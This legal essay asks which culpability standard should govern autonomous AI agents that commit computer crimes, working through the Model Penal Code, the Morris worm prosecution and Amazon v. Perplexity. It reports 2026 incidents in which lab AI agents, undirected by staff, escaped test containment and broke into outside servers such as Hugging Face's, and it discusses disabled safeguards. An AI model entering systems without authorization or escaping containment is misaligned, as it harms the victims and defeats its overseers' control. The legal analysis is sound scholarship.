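# Which culpability standard should apply when autonomous AI agents commit computer crimes

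## The problem and the four degrees of fault

The main American computer crime law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who enter other people's computers without permission, and the states have their own versions. In 2026, AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, began to break into computers on their own. OpenAI revealed in July that its system had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, and Anthropic, Meta and Google then made similar disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that no human at these companies directed or even suggested a break-in. A person who did the same things would almost certainly face charges. According to the law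 firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to get into another organization's systems would be committing a crime. When an agent does it, perhaps no one has committed a crime, even though the break-in has a victim.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. But the substitution matters legally, because an employee has a mental state that a prosecutor can prove. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

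Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and the dispute over AI agents is largely about which state of mind should be enough. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave ABC News the analogy of a tiger owner who put no lock on the cage and did not intend what the tiger did, but knew that it could happen. Patel was describing purpose and Nelson something close to recklessness. On the same facts, a lab could be guilty under Nelson's standard but not under Patel's.

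### The Model Penal Code's definitions

The usual vocabulary for these distinctions comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from 1962. The Code has no legal force itself, but many state legislatures have copied it in whole or in part. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2023) notes that the Code's official commentary lists thirty-four state codes that it influenced. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* follows the Code almost word for word. Other states change the labels, most often by writing "intentionally" where the Code has "purposely".

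Congress never adopted the Code. *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, says that a national commission counted 78 mental-state terms in the main federal criminal title alone, and in 1971 proposed definitions like the Code's. The Senate passed a bill in 1978, but it never became law. Federal statutes still had no uniform definitions in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026). Federal judges do borrow from the Code when interpreting statutes, so its four categories are a reasonable yardstick even for federal crimes.

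Section 2.02 of the Code defines the four degrees of fault. A person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly when he is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not he wants it. He acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. An ordinary slip is therefore not criminal negligence, though it may well be enough for a civil suit. Strict liability ranks below all four because it requires no proof of fault, and the Code confines it almost entirely to minor violations.

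Suppose a builder fixing a bracket to a shared wall drills through his neighbor's cable. The neighbor's loss is the same whatever the builder's state of mind, but the degree of fault differs. The builder acts with purpose if he drills there to silence the neighbor's television. He acts with knowledge if he bears no grudge but his plans show the cable behind that exact spot, and he drills anyway because moving the bracket would take the afternoon. He is reckless if he has no plans, the neighbor has mentioned a cable somewhere along that stretch of wall, and he takes the chance without fetching his detector from the van. He is negligent if he never thinks of a cable, although a socket sits a hand's width from his drill bit and any competent builder would have checked. If that lapse is gross enough, it is criminal negligence. If he read the plans and scanned the wall, but the plans were wrong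 and the detector was faulty, he would be liable only under strict liability.

These degrees are harder to separate than they look. Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. A builder who avoids looking at the plans because he is fairly sure they show a cable therefore still counts as knowing about the cable. Federal courts reach a similar result through the doctrine of willful blindness. According to Foster, the doctrine requires that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Critics of the Code have complained that it draws no clear boundary between a "high probability" of a fact, the test for knowledge, and a "substantial risk" of it, the test for recklessness.

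The boundary between recklessness and negligence depends on awareness. Foster notes that courts may differ on whether a defendant must have been aware of the risk itself or only of the facts that gave rise to it. A builder who saw the socket but never drew the obvious conclusion could be reckless only under the second test. The difference matters a good deal for a company whose logs contain warnings that nobody has put together.

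The risk must also be "unjustifiable", which depends on the reason for taking it. A builder who drills without a detector to reach a leaking gas pipe takes the same risk as one who can't be bothered to fetch the detector, but has a much better reason. A lab will similarly argue that testing dangerous abilities before release is worth some risk to others. That argument is fair, but it justifies only the risk that the test needed.

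The definitions also leave open how to treat repeated acts. A builder who drills ten thousand holes a year can be practically certain that one of them will hit a cable, though the chance for any single hole is tiny. Most people would call this a risk of the trade and ask how careful he was, rather than say he knew he would damage someone's property, but the wording of section 2.02 does not require that answer. A lab that launches thousands of agents is in much the same position.

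Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts *People v. Knoller*, a California prosecution in which the harm came through something the defendant controlled. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs. The dogs had threatened people and other animals or gotten out of control about thirty times, and neighbors and professionals had advised her to muzzle and train them. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbor. She was charged with second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court held that the charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering life, but not to have wanted anyone dead, and the case did not depend on what the dogs intended.

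### A mental state for each element

The elements of a crime are the conduct, the circumstances around it and, for some crimes, a result. The Code attaches a mental state to each element separately, whereas older law tended to look for one state of mind per offense. Suppose a statute prohibits damaging another person's property. In the builder's case, the conduct is the drilling, the result is the damage, and the circumstance is that the cable belongs to someone else. If he sees the cable and deliberately cuts it, honestly believing it is a dead line that belongs to his client, he acts with purpose as to the damage but is mistaken about who owns the cable.

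Whether he is guilty depends on the statute's wording. If the statute covers anyone who "knowingly damages the property of another", section 2.02(4) extends "knowingly" to every element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. The builder is not guilty, because he did not know the cable was the neighbor's. England treats arson the same way, so a person who damages a building he believes to be his own does not commit arson. If the statute mentions no mental state, section 2.02(3) makes recklessness the default. The builder is then guilty only if he realized the cable might well be the neighbor's and cut it anyway.

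Under section 2.02(5), proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Without that rule, a spiteful builder charged with recklessness could argue that he had not merely taken a risk, because he was certain he would hit the cable. Under the rule, a law that holds labs liable for recklessness also covers knowledge and purpose, so the policy choice is about the minimum level of fault to require.

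England finds that state courts have struggled with these Code provisions and have often exploited their weak drafting to impose strict liability on some element of an offense. When Congress leaves the mental state out of a statute, federal courts presume that it meant to require one, and they usually choose knowledge rather than the lower standard of recklessness. Criminal negligence is rare in federal law. Foster gives a few exceptions, including a kind of containment offense that punishes anyone who negligently lets a federal prisoner escape.

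Element-by-element analysis is especially important for hacking because entering a computer is usually innocent. Lack of permission makes it a crime, so liability depends heavily on the mental state required for that element. England reports that the Code's commentary treats false imprisonment similarly, requiring that a person who "knowingly restrains another unlawfully" know both that he is restraining someone and that the restraint is unlawful. Federal prosecutors work under a comparable rule for the CFAA. Johnson cites Justice Department guidance that they must be ready to prove the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized.

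A lab employee in the builder's place knows that he has launched an agent, but he may not know that it will enter an outside computer. If he doesn't know about the entry, he can hardly know that it is unauthorized. To prove knowledge, a prosecutor must show that he knew both. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor must show that he saw a substantial risk of unauthorized entry and took it without good reason, which is a much more promising case to make.

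The difference between knowledge and recklessness can also change a sentence. In *Borden v. United States* (2021, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court decided whether a conviction for reckless assault counted as a "violent felony" under a federal gun law. If it did, Borden faced at least fifteen years in prison instead of at most ten. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, reasoned that force is directed at a victim when used purposely or knowingly, but not when used recklessly. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result on other grounds, giving Borden a majority.

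### Criminal and civil liability

Only the government can prosecute a crime. It must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison for a person, a fine for a person or a company, and lasting damage to a reputation. The victim typically brings a civil case, but anyone with a legal claim can, including a government agency. The plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something.

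Civil law also tends to require less fault. An article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to bill the government, maximize receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent starts to inflate the bills. Health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital did. At worst, somebody trained or supervised the agent carelessly. That won't support a fraud conviction, but it could support a civil negligence claim, and some civil statutes let a court double or triple the damages.

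Much of the legal discussion of the 2026 intrusions has moved in this direction. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Ohm pointed to state negligence and product-liability claims and to laws against unfair or deceptive practices. On September 29, 2026, a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction against further unauthorized access but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

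However, a civil suit can still require proof of intent. Some hacking statutes, including the CFAA, allow both prosecutions and private suits. A plaintiff who sues under such a statute has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor, but must still prove the state of mind that the statute requires. An ordinary negligence claim has no such requirement, so the choice of claim can matter as much as the choice between a civil and a criminal court.

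### Who can be a defendant

Present law has no way to charge the agent itself. The American Law Institute defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and a program is none of these. It defines an "act" as a bodily movement, which an agent cannot make. A program also has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe duties, so the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, treats it as a tool. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology quotes the principle that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article on designing agents to obey the law, uses the conditional when it describes agents as increasingly capable of actions that "would be illegal if performed by humans".

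A legislature could change this, since corporations are legal persons only because the law made them so. But an agent has no assets to pay a fine, and prison would not punish it. A court that treated an agent as a person would still have to establish what it intended, and the Mondaq article expresses doubt that anyone could reliably do so from the model's inner workings.

That leaves the company, the user and the staff who built the agent, launched it or were supposed to be watching it. Courts are reluctant to imprison someone for an act that he did not commit, order or know about. In the United States this reluctance has a constitutional basis, because due process generally requires some personal blame before a criminal punishment that severe. An engineer who ran a routine test is a poor target for prosecution unless he knew something that should have stopped him.

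The company is the more natural defendant, but it has no mind of its own. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, it is liable for what its employees and legal agents do within their work and for its benefit, so a prosecutor must normally first find an employee with the guilty state of mind. An AI agent is not an employee, and nobody has yet shown that it is a legal agent in the relevant sense. Such cases are hard to win even when prosecutors can identify human decision-makers. After three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that executives had known of the design flaw and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

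The user is whoever gave the system its task or was meant to supervise it. That person can be blamed simply for being the nearest human. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the part of the company, Just Security reports, and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In the labs' own tests, the lab both built and ran the agent, so there was no customer to blame.

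So a court has to decide whose act it was. Criminal liability under the Code starts from a voluntary act, or from a failure to act where the law imposed a duty. An employee who starts a test has acted, but the break-in may come days later and through steps he never imagined. If the complaint is that the lab failed to contain its agent, someone must identify the duty it breached. The court must also decide whether to consider the state of mind of the engineer who started the test, the colleague who had read about an earlier escape, the executive who set the schedule, or all of them together. Neither question arises in the builder's case, because the same man held the drill and either knew or didn't know about the cable.

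## The Morris worm, 1988: what exactly must be intended

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was and did not mean to stop anyone's computer from working. But the worm spread much faster than he had calculated, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities slowed severely or crashed. The government prosecuted him under the CFAA, and the central question in his appeal was whether a conviction required intent to cause the damage or only intent to break in.

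### A worm that copied itself too often

*United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, describes the worm's design. Morris gave the worm four ways into a computer: a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program for looking up other users, a feature that let trusted users move between machines without a password, and password guessing. To keep the worm unobtrusive, he had it check whether a machine already had a copy before copying itself there, because several copies would slow the machine and eventually crash it. A programmer could keep the worm out by setting a machine to answer "yes" falsely, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a "yes".

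One in seven was far too often, because Morris had underestimated how many times the worm would check the same machine. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. By then the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The worm reached up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Most sites removed it within two days and suffered no permanent damage, though dealing with it cost individual sites from $200 to more than $53,000. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, a Cornell commission concluded that the worm was not the act of a criminal and speculated that Morris might not have considered its purpose or effect. A jury still convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to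 three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### Access and damage as separate elements

The 1986 version of the statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" a covered computer without authorization, damages information or prevents authorized use, and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more within a year. Grammatically, "intentionally" could apply only to the access or also to the damage. Morris argued that it applied to both. If he was right, the government had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers, and it probably could not.

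Prosecutors relied on the comma after "authorization", which separated the access from the damage. The court did not think the comma was decisive, since judges had often applied a mental-state word in other statutes to later phrases regardless of punctuation. It looked at the drafting history instead. The original 1984 law used "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the misuse or destruction of data. In 1986 Congress replaced it with a single "intentionally", next to the access.

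Prosecutors also noted that other subsections of the CFAA still stated a mental state twice, which they took as a sign that Congress repeated the requirement wherever it wanted a second one. Morris replied that those subsections used two different mental states and so had to mention both. The court found this plausible, but the 1984 version of his own offense had used the same mental-state word twice, so Congress had dropped the second requirement.

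Morris's best evidence came from the committee reports. The Senate's report described the new offense as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House's report called it "malicious damage". The court dismissed these remarks as isolated language, which is the least convincing part of its opinion, because both were about this offense. Still, the change in the statute's text is better evidence of what Congress enacted than a loose description of the offense.

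The reason for changing "knowingly" to "intentionally" also supported the government. The U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. No. 432* (1986) explains that "knowingly" might cover a person who signed on to a computer legitimately and then stumbled into someone else's files, because a jury could infer that he had been practically certain such a mistake would happen. The committee preferred "intentionally", which it took to mean that the conduct or result was the person's "conscious objective". Because the committee was worried about accidental entry, not accidental damage, the court held that the government had to prove only intentional access.

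Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send mail to other machines on the network. The Second Circuit rejected this too, because he had exploited a hole in the mail program rather than using it to send mail, and the worm guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. By the same reasoning, the fact that a server accepts ordinary internet traffic does not give an AI agent permission to enter it by exploiting a flaw.

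A second appeals court considered the damage question in 1996. The Bank of Hawaii had recently fired Bernadette Sablan from its Guam branch when she entered the closed bank and logged in with an old password. Several files were badly damaged, though she said she had only opened them and logged off. She argued that due process required a mental state for every element, including the damage. Chief Judge Hug (1996), in *United States v. Sablan*, followed the Morris ruling and rejected the constitutional argument. He reasoned that the Supreme Court's presumption in favor of a mental state covers the elements that make otherwise innocent conduct criminal, and that a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorization is not acting innocently.

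Sablan could be punished for damage she didn't intend because she had already done something wrong on purpose. A lab whose agent broke out by accident has done no deliberate wrong, so Hug's reasoning would not justify punishing it for the resulting damage. A statute that punished the lab would need another basis for blame, such as recklessness in running the agent.

### How Congress rewrote the damage offense

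In 1994 Congress removed the access requirement from the damage offense. The new version punished anyone who knowingly transmitted a program or command, either intending it to cause damage or with "reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that it would. That is the Model Penal Code's formula for recklessness. The reckless version was a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in prison. Between 1994 and 1996, a person could therefore commit a federal crime by recklessly sending out harmful code, without intending to enter a computer. A lab could still have denied that it knowingly transmitted anything to the victim, but the offense would have fit the case of an escaped agent better than the present ones do.

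The 1994 version also had a gap, because a hacker who broke in on purpose but caused damage by accident was no longer guilty of the damage offense. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) called this an open invitation to hackers and argued that "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". Congress therefore restored the access requirement for reckless and accidental damage, so employees and other authorized users would be liable only for damage they intended.

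Congress has since amended the details, but the three offenses it created in 1996 are still in force. The table is based on the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* and gives the maximum prison term for a first conviction.

| Offense | State of mind for the access or transmission | State of mind for the damage | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intentional | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
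| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | Reckless | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorization | None, but the access must cause both damage and loss | 1 year |

The listed harms are losses of at least $5,000 within a year, interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to a federal computer used for justice, defense or national security, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. Under (A), the maximum sentence rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

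Under this text, prosecutors would probably charge Morris with violating (B). He knew that several copies could crash a machine, which is why he built in the check, and he then weakened the check to protect the worm. If a jury believed that he had failed to see the danger, (C) would still cover him, but as a misdemeanor. A charge under (A) would be harder to prove, since he wanted the infected machines to keep running so that nobody would notice the worm.

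The fault that (a)(5) requires for damage thus ranges from intent to none, but both (B) and (C) still require intentional access. The Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model instruction that judges in the western states can read to juries, lists intentional unauthorized access and reckless damage as separate elements. A lab that was only reckless about whether its agent would break in does not meet the first element, however bad the damage.

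Section 1030(a)(2), the basic access offense, does not require damage. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains information. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that merely reading the information counts as obtaining it. The law protects any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which includes practically everything connected to the internet. The maximum sentence is one year, or five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. An agent that reads one file on a stranger's server has committed the act this offense describes, but the offense also requires that somebody intended the access.

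Victims can sue under section 1030(g) for compensation or an injunction. The conduct must involve one of the first five harms listed above, so damage to ten computers is not enough by itself. The $5,000 threshold is easy to reach because "loss" includes the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the system. A victim who relies only on financial loss can recover only economic damages. Every victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

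A victim who sues must also prove the same state of mind that a prosecutor must, and the U.S. Code bars any suit under this subsection for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. That would bar a claim that a lab carelessly built an agent prone to breaking out. The victim would do better with a state negligence claim, which the bar does not cover.

### From a worm to an AI agent

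Morris was convicted even though he did not pick his victims one by one, gave the worm no orders after releasing it, and quickly lost control of it. For this reason, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, treats his case as guidance. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 civil case in which a Georgia federal court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent after a carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system.

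Both cases are weaker precedents against a lab than they seem, because each defendant intended the entry and only its effects went wrong. Porsche meant its update to reach customers' cars, and Morris designed his worm to enter other people's machines.

Suppose a lab tells an agent to break into a dummy server on a closed network. The agent finds a flaw in the software that isolates the network, escapes and breaks into a stranger's server. The lab intended the agent to access the dummy server and stay out of everyone else's. Cohen and colleagues argue that disabling an agent's safeguards could amount to recklessness under (B), but (B) applies recklessness only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the lab intended the entry. Morris would be a much better precedent against a lab that put an agent on the open internet and told it to get into whatever it could. The prosecutor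 would not have to prove that the lab knew which computers the agent would enter or what it would break there.

The case is harder when the lab doesn't want a break-in but knows, in the Model Penal Code's sense, that one is practically certain. The U.S. Senate report suggests that such knowledge is not enough, because the committee wanted the law to require that the entry be the defendant's conscious objective. But a committee report does not bind a court, and a jury may be reluctant to believe that a company did not intend something it fully expected.

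Older cases give little help. Kerr (2018), writing well before AI agents existed, observed that defendants had disputed the mental state in access statutes only where the statute also required damage. Like Morris, they typically admitted knowing that they had no permission but denied meaning any harm. A lab whose agent broke into a computer would instead deny knowing that the access was unauthorized. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in.

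Access that began as a lab's accident could also become intentional during an incident. The 1986 Senate report said that anyone who entered a computer by mistake should withdraw immediately, and it treated anyone who deliberately stayed as an intentional offender. If engineers found their agent inside a stranger's server and let it continue to see how far it would get, they could no longer call the access an accident. Morris tried to stop his worm, but he had intended its entries from the start.

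The CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer. Morris had written all four of the worm's methods of entry, and he did not dispute on appeal that its entries counted as his own. An AI agent may get in by a method that nobody at the lab wrote or even knew about, so the lab could well dispute that the access was its own.

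## Amazon v. Perplexity, 2026: whose act is it when an agent enters a computer

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether a company "accesses" a website when its AI agent uses the site. Although the agent was a shopping assistant that had not escaped containment, no other appellate ruling comes as close to deciding whether a lab itself enters a computer when its agent does. A court must decide that before it can consider what the lab intended.

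### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products on sites such as Amazon. As Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It shops through the user's Amazon account, so it reaches password-protected pages.

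Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this afterward. Amazon would have blocked the Assistant if it could have recognized it. Browsers normally identify themselves with a short line of text called a user-agent string, but Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon briefly blocked the Assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the CFAA's basic access offense and its California counterpart.

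On March 9, 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. She based her decision mainly on permission. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the shoppers had agreed to let the Assistant into their accounts, but she held that their consent could not replace Amazon's.

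Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a site that gathered users' contacts from several social networks and, with their permission, sent promotional messages through Facebook. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction until it could rule.

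### Why the court said the user entered

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction without deciding whether Perplexity had permission. Smith, writing for all three judges, concluded that Perplexity had probably never accessed the computer, and a defendant who never accessed it does not need permission.

He took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that described it as entering a computer system or part of one. He then looked at which machines communicated with each other, using a description from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and several allies filed in support of Perplexity. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant reads the displayed page and may send what it finds to Perplexity, but Perplexity's servers never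 contact Amazon's.

But a person can also enter a computer using a tool, so Smith next asked whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The Assistant itself could not be the one who entered, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a human being or an organization. Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", however advanced it might be. Either the user or Perplexity had to be using the tool, and he decided it was the user. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry.

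Neither side had a precedent that settled this. The court in *Power Ventures* assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether it had permission. Perplexity cited a district court ruling that BrandTotal did not access Facebook's computers when its browser extension recorded data that Facebook sent to users. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant seemed to do more than collect data passively.

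He also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applies in civil suits under the CFAA too, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. He warned that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a federal crime.

Several lawyers think the ruling depends on the path of the traffic. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the ruling decides who accessed the computer by where the agent communicates from. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit. The opinion only partly supports this reading. If the absence of a direct connection had been enough, Smith would not have needed to ask who was using the tool. Still, he says little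 about why he concluded it was the user. The user gave the order, but Perplexity's servers supplied the directions for carrying it out, so it probably mattered a lot that the browser was on the user's computer.

### Criticisms and replies

Wu agrees with the result but doubts that the reasoning will last, because agents increasingly run on their providers' machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If the test is where the agent runs, the same request for paper towels is the user's act in one product and possibly the company's act in another. Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. An agent doing a user's task would presumably share the user's permission, unless the provider used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting Amazon's prices for a database.

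Amazon disputed that the user had chosen to enter its computers. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, it argued that a user may say only "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's software picks Amazon, presents the stored password and clicks through the site. "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions", Amazon wrote. This argument is strong when the user names no store, but the opinion describes a user who directs the Assistant to find something on Amazon. The court refused the rehearing on September 10, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

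Amazon also complained that website owners had lost control over which agents may enter their sites. Smith answered in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Wu adds that Amazon can close the accounts of customers who break those terms, though nothing in the record suggests that it has done so to any Comet user. Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", that shops on other retailers' sites.

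*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, is less sure. He expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users and hold it responsible once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He compares the case with Ticketmaster's successful suit against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers get scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Under Smith's reasoning, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued only the brokers.

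Goldman also asks what happens to the users. Smith worried that Amazon's theory would make them accomplices, but under his own theory they are the ones who entered. They have a good defense, since their accounts and passwords were valid. Wu argues that a user who is allowed to enter does not lose that right by choosing the wrong software, and cites a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision under the California statute. The court held that taking data by a method the website forbids does not violate the statute if taking the data is generally allowed.

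### What remains undecided

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists several questions the court did not reach, including whether Perplexity acted without authorization and whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 loss. Smith also left open whether a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself gains entry, and whether Amazon could win on another theory, such as a tort claim. He decided only, on an early record, that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, and the case has gone back to the district court. Evidence about how Perplexity's servers steer the Assistant could still change the result.

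The opinion also does not address what "intentionally" requires. Perplexity had argued that software has no intent of its own and that any intent belonged to the user, but Smith did not need to rule on this once he had found that Perplexity did not access anything. Perplexity would have had trouble denying intent, because it offered the Assistant for shopping on sites like Amazon and knew from Amazon's complaints that the Assistant was going there. A lab whose agent escapes, by contrast, has a weak argument that the access was not its own and a much better one that it never meant the access to happen.

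### An agent with no outside user

If a lab tests an agent on its own servers, using a task its staff wrote, and the agent gets into a stranger's computer, the lab has neither of the facts that helped Perplexity. The lab's machines sent the commands, and no customer asked for anything. Even if the traffic passed through somebody else's server on the way, it would be odd for that to help the lab, since hackers routinely send their traffic through other people's machines.

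On one reading, the lab therefore accessed the computer. If an agent is a tool, whoever uses it enters the computer, and in an internal test only the lab uses it. The statute's "whoever" includes companies. Wu's test gives the same answer, because the errand was the lab's own and there was no outside user whose permission it could share. The lab could object that it never chose the victim. But if a shopper who asks for paper towels accesses whichever store the Assistant picks, a lab that sets its agent a goal accesses whichever server the agent picks. The lab would be relying on Amazon's best argument against Perplexity, and a court that rejected that argument in one case would have trouble accepting it in the other.

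On the other reading, nobody accessed the computer intentionally, since no human decided to break in. Above the Law, a legal news site, adds that OpenAI had shown it wanted to keep its model contained. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins are unlikely to be CFAA violations. A stronger version of this argument is that the lab did not access the computer at all, just as a man whose dog digs under the fence has not entered his neighbor's garden, even if he should have kept the dog indoors.

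If a driver's brakes fail and his car rolls through a garden fence, he has entered the garden, though not on purpose. The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant a tool, which makes an agent seem more like the car. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can look for a way in and a car can't. But the statute has no third category. If an agent's choices meant that the entry was not the lab's act, it would not be the shopper's act either, and the court treated the shopper as the one who entered.

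The better view is that the lab accessed the computer but not intentionally, and that lack of intent defeats a charge under the present CFAA. Which part of the offense is missing determines what Congress would have to change. If the lab performed the act, Congress could cover the lab's conduct by replacing "intentionally" with a lower standard, but if nobody performed it, Congress would also have to redefine the prohibited conduct.

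California's statute already has broader wording, covering a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". Smith held that this did not help Amazon, because liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access. A lab that launched the agent would find it harder to deny that it caused the access, but it could still deny that it did so knowingly.

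### The innocent-agent rule

Criminal law has long had a way to attribute one person's act to another. Suppose the builder from the earlier example wants his neighbor's cable cut and tells his apprentice that it is a dead line belonging to their client. If the apprentice believes him and cuts it, the apprentice is innocent and the builder is as guilty as if he had cut it himself.

Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a person is accountable for another's conduct if he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" while having the state of mind that the offense requires. *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) repeats this rule almost word for word. Lawyers call the apprentice an innocent agent, using "agent" in the legal sense.

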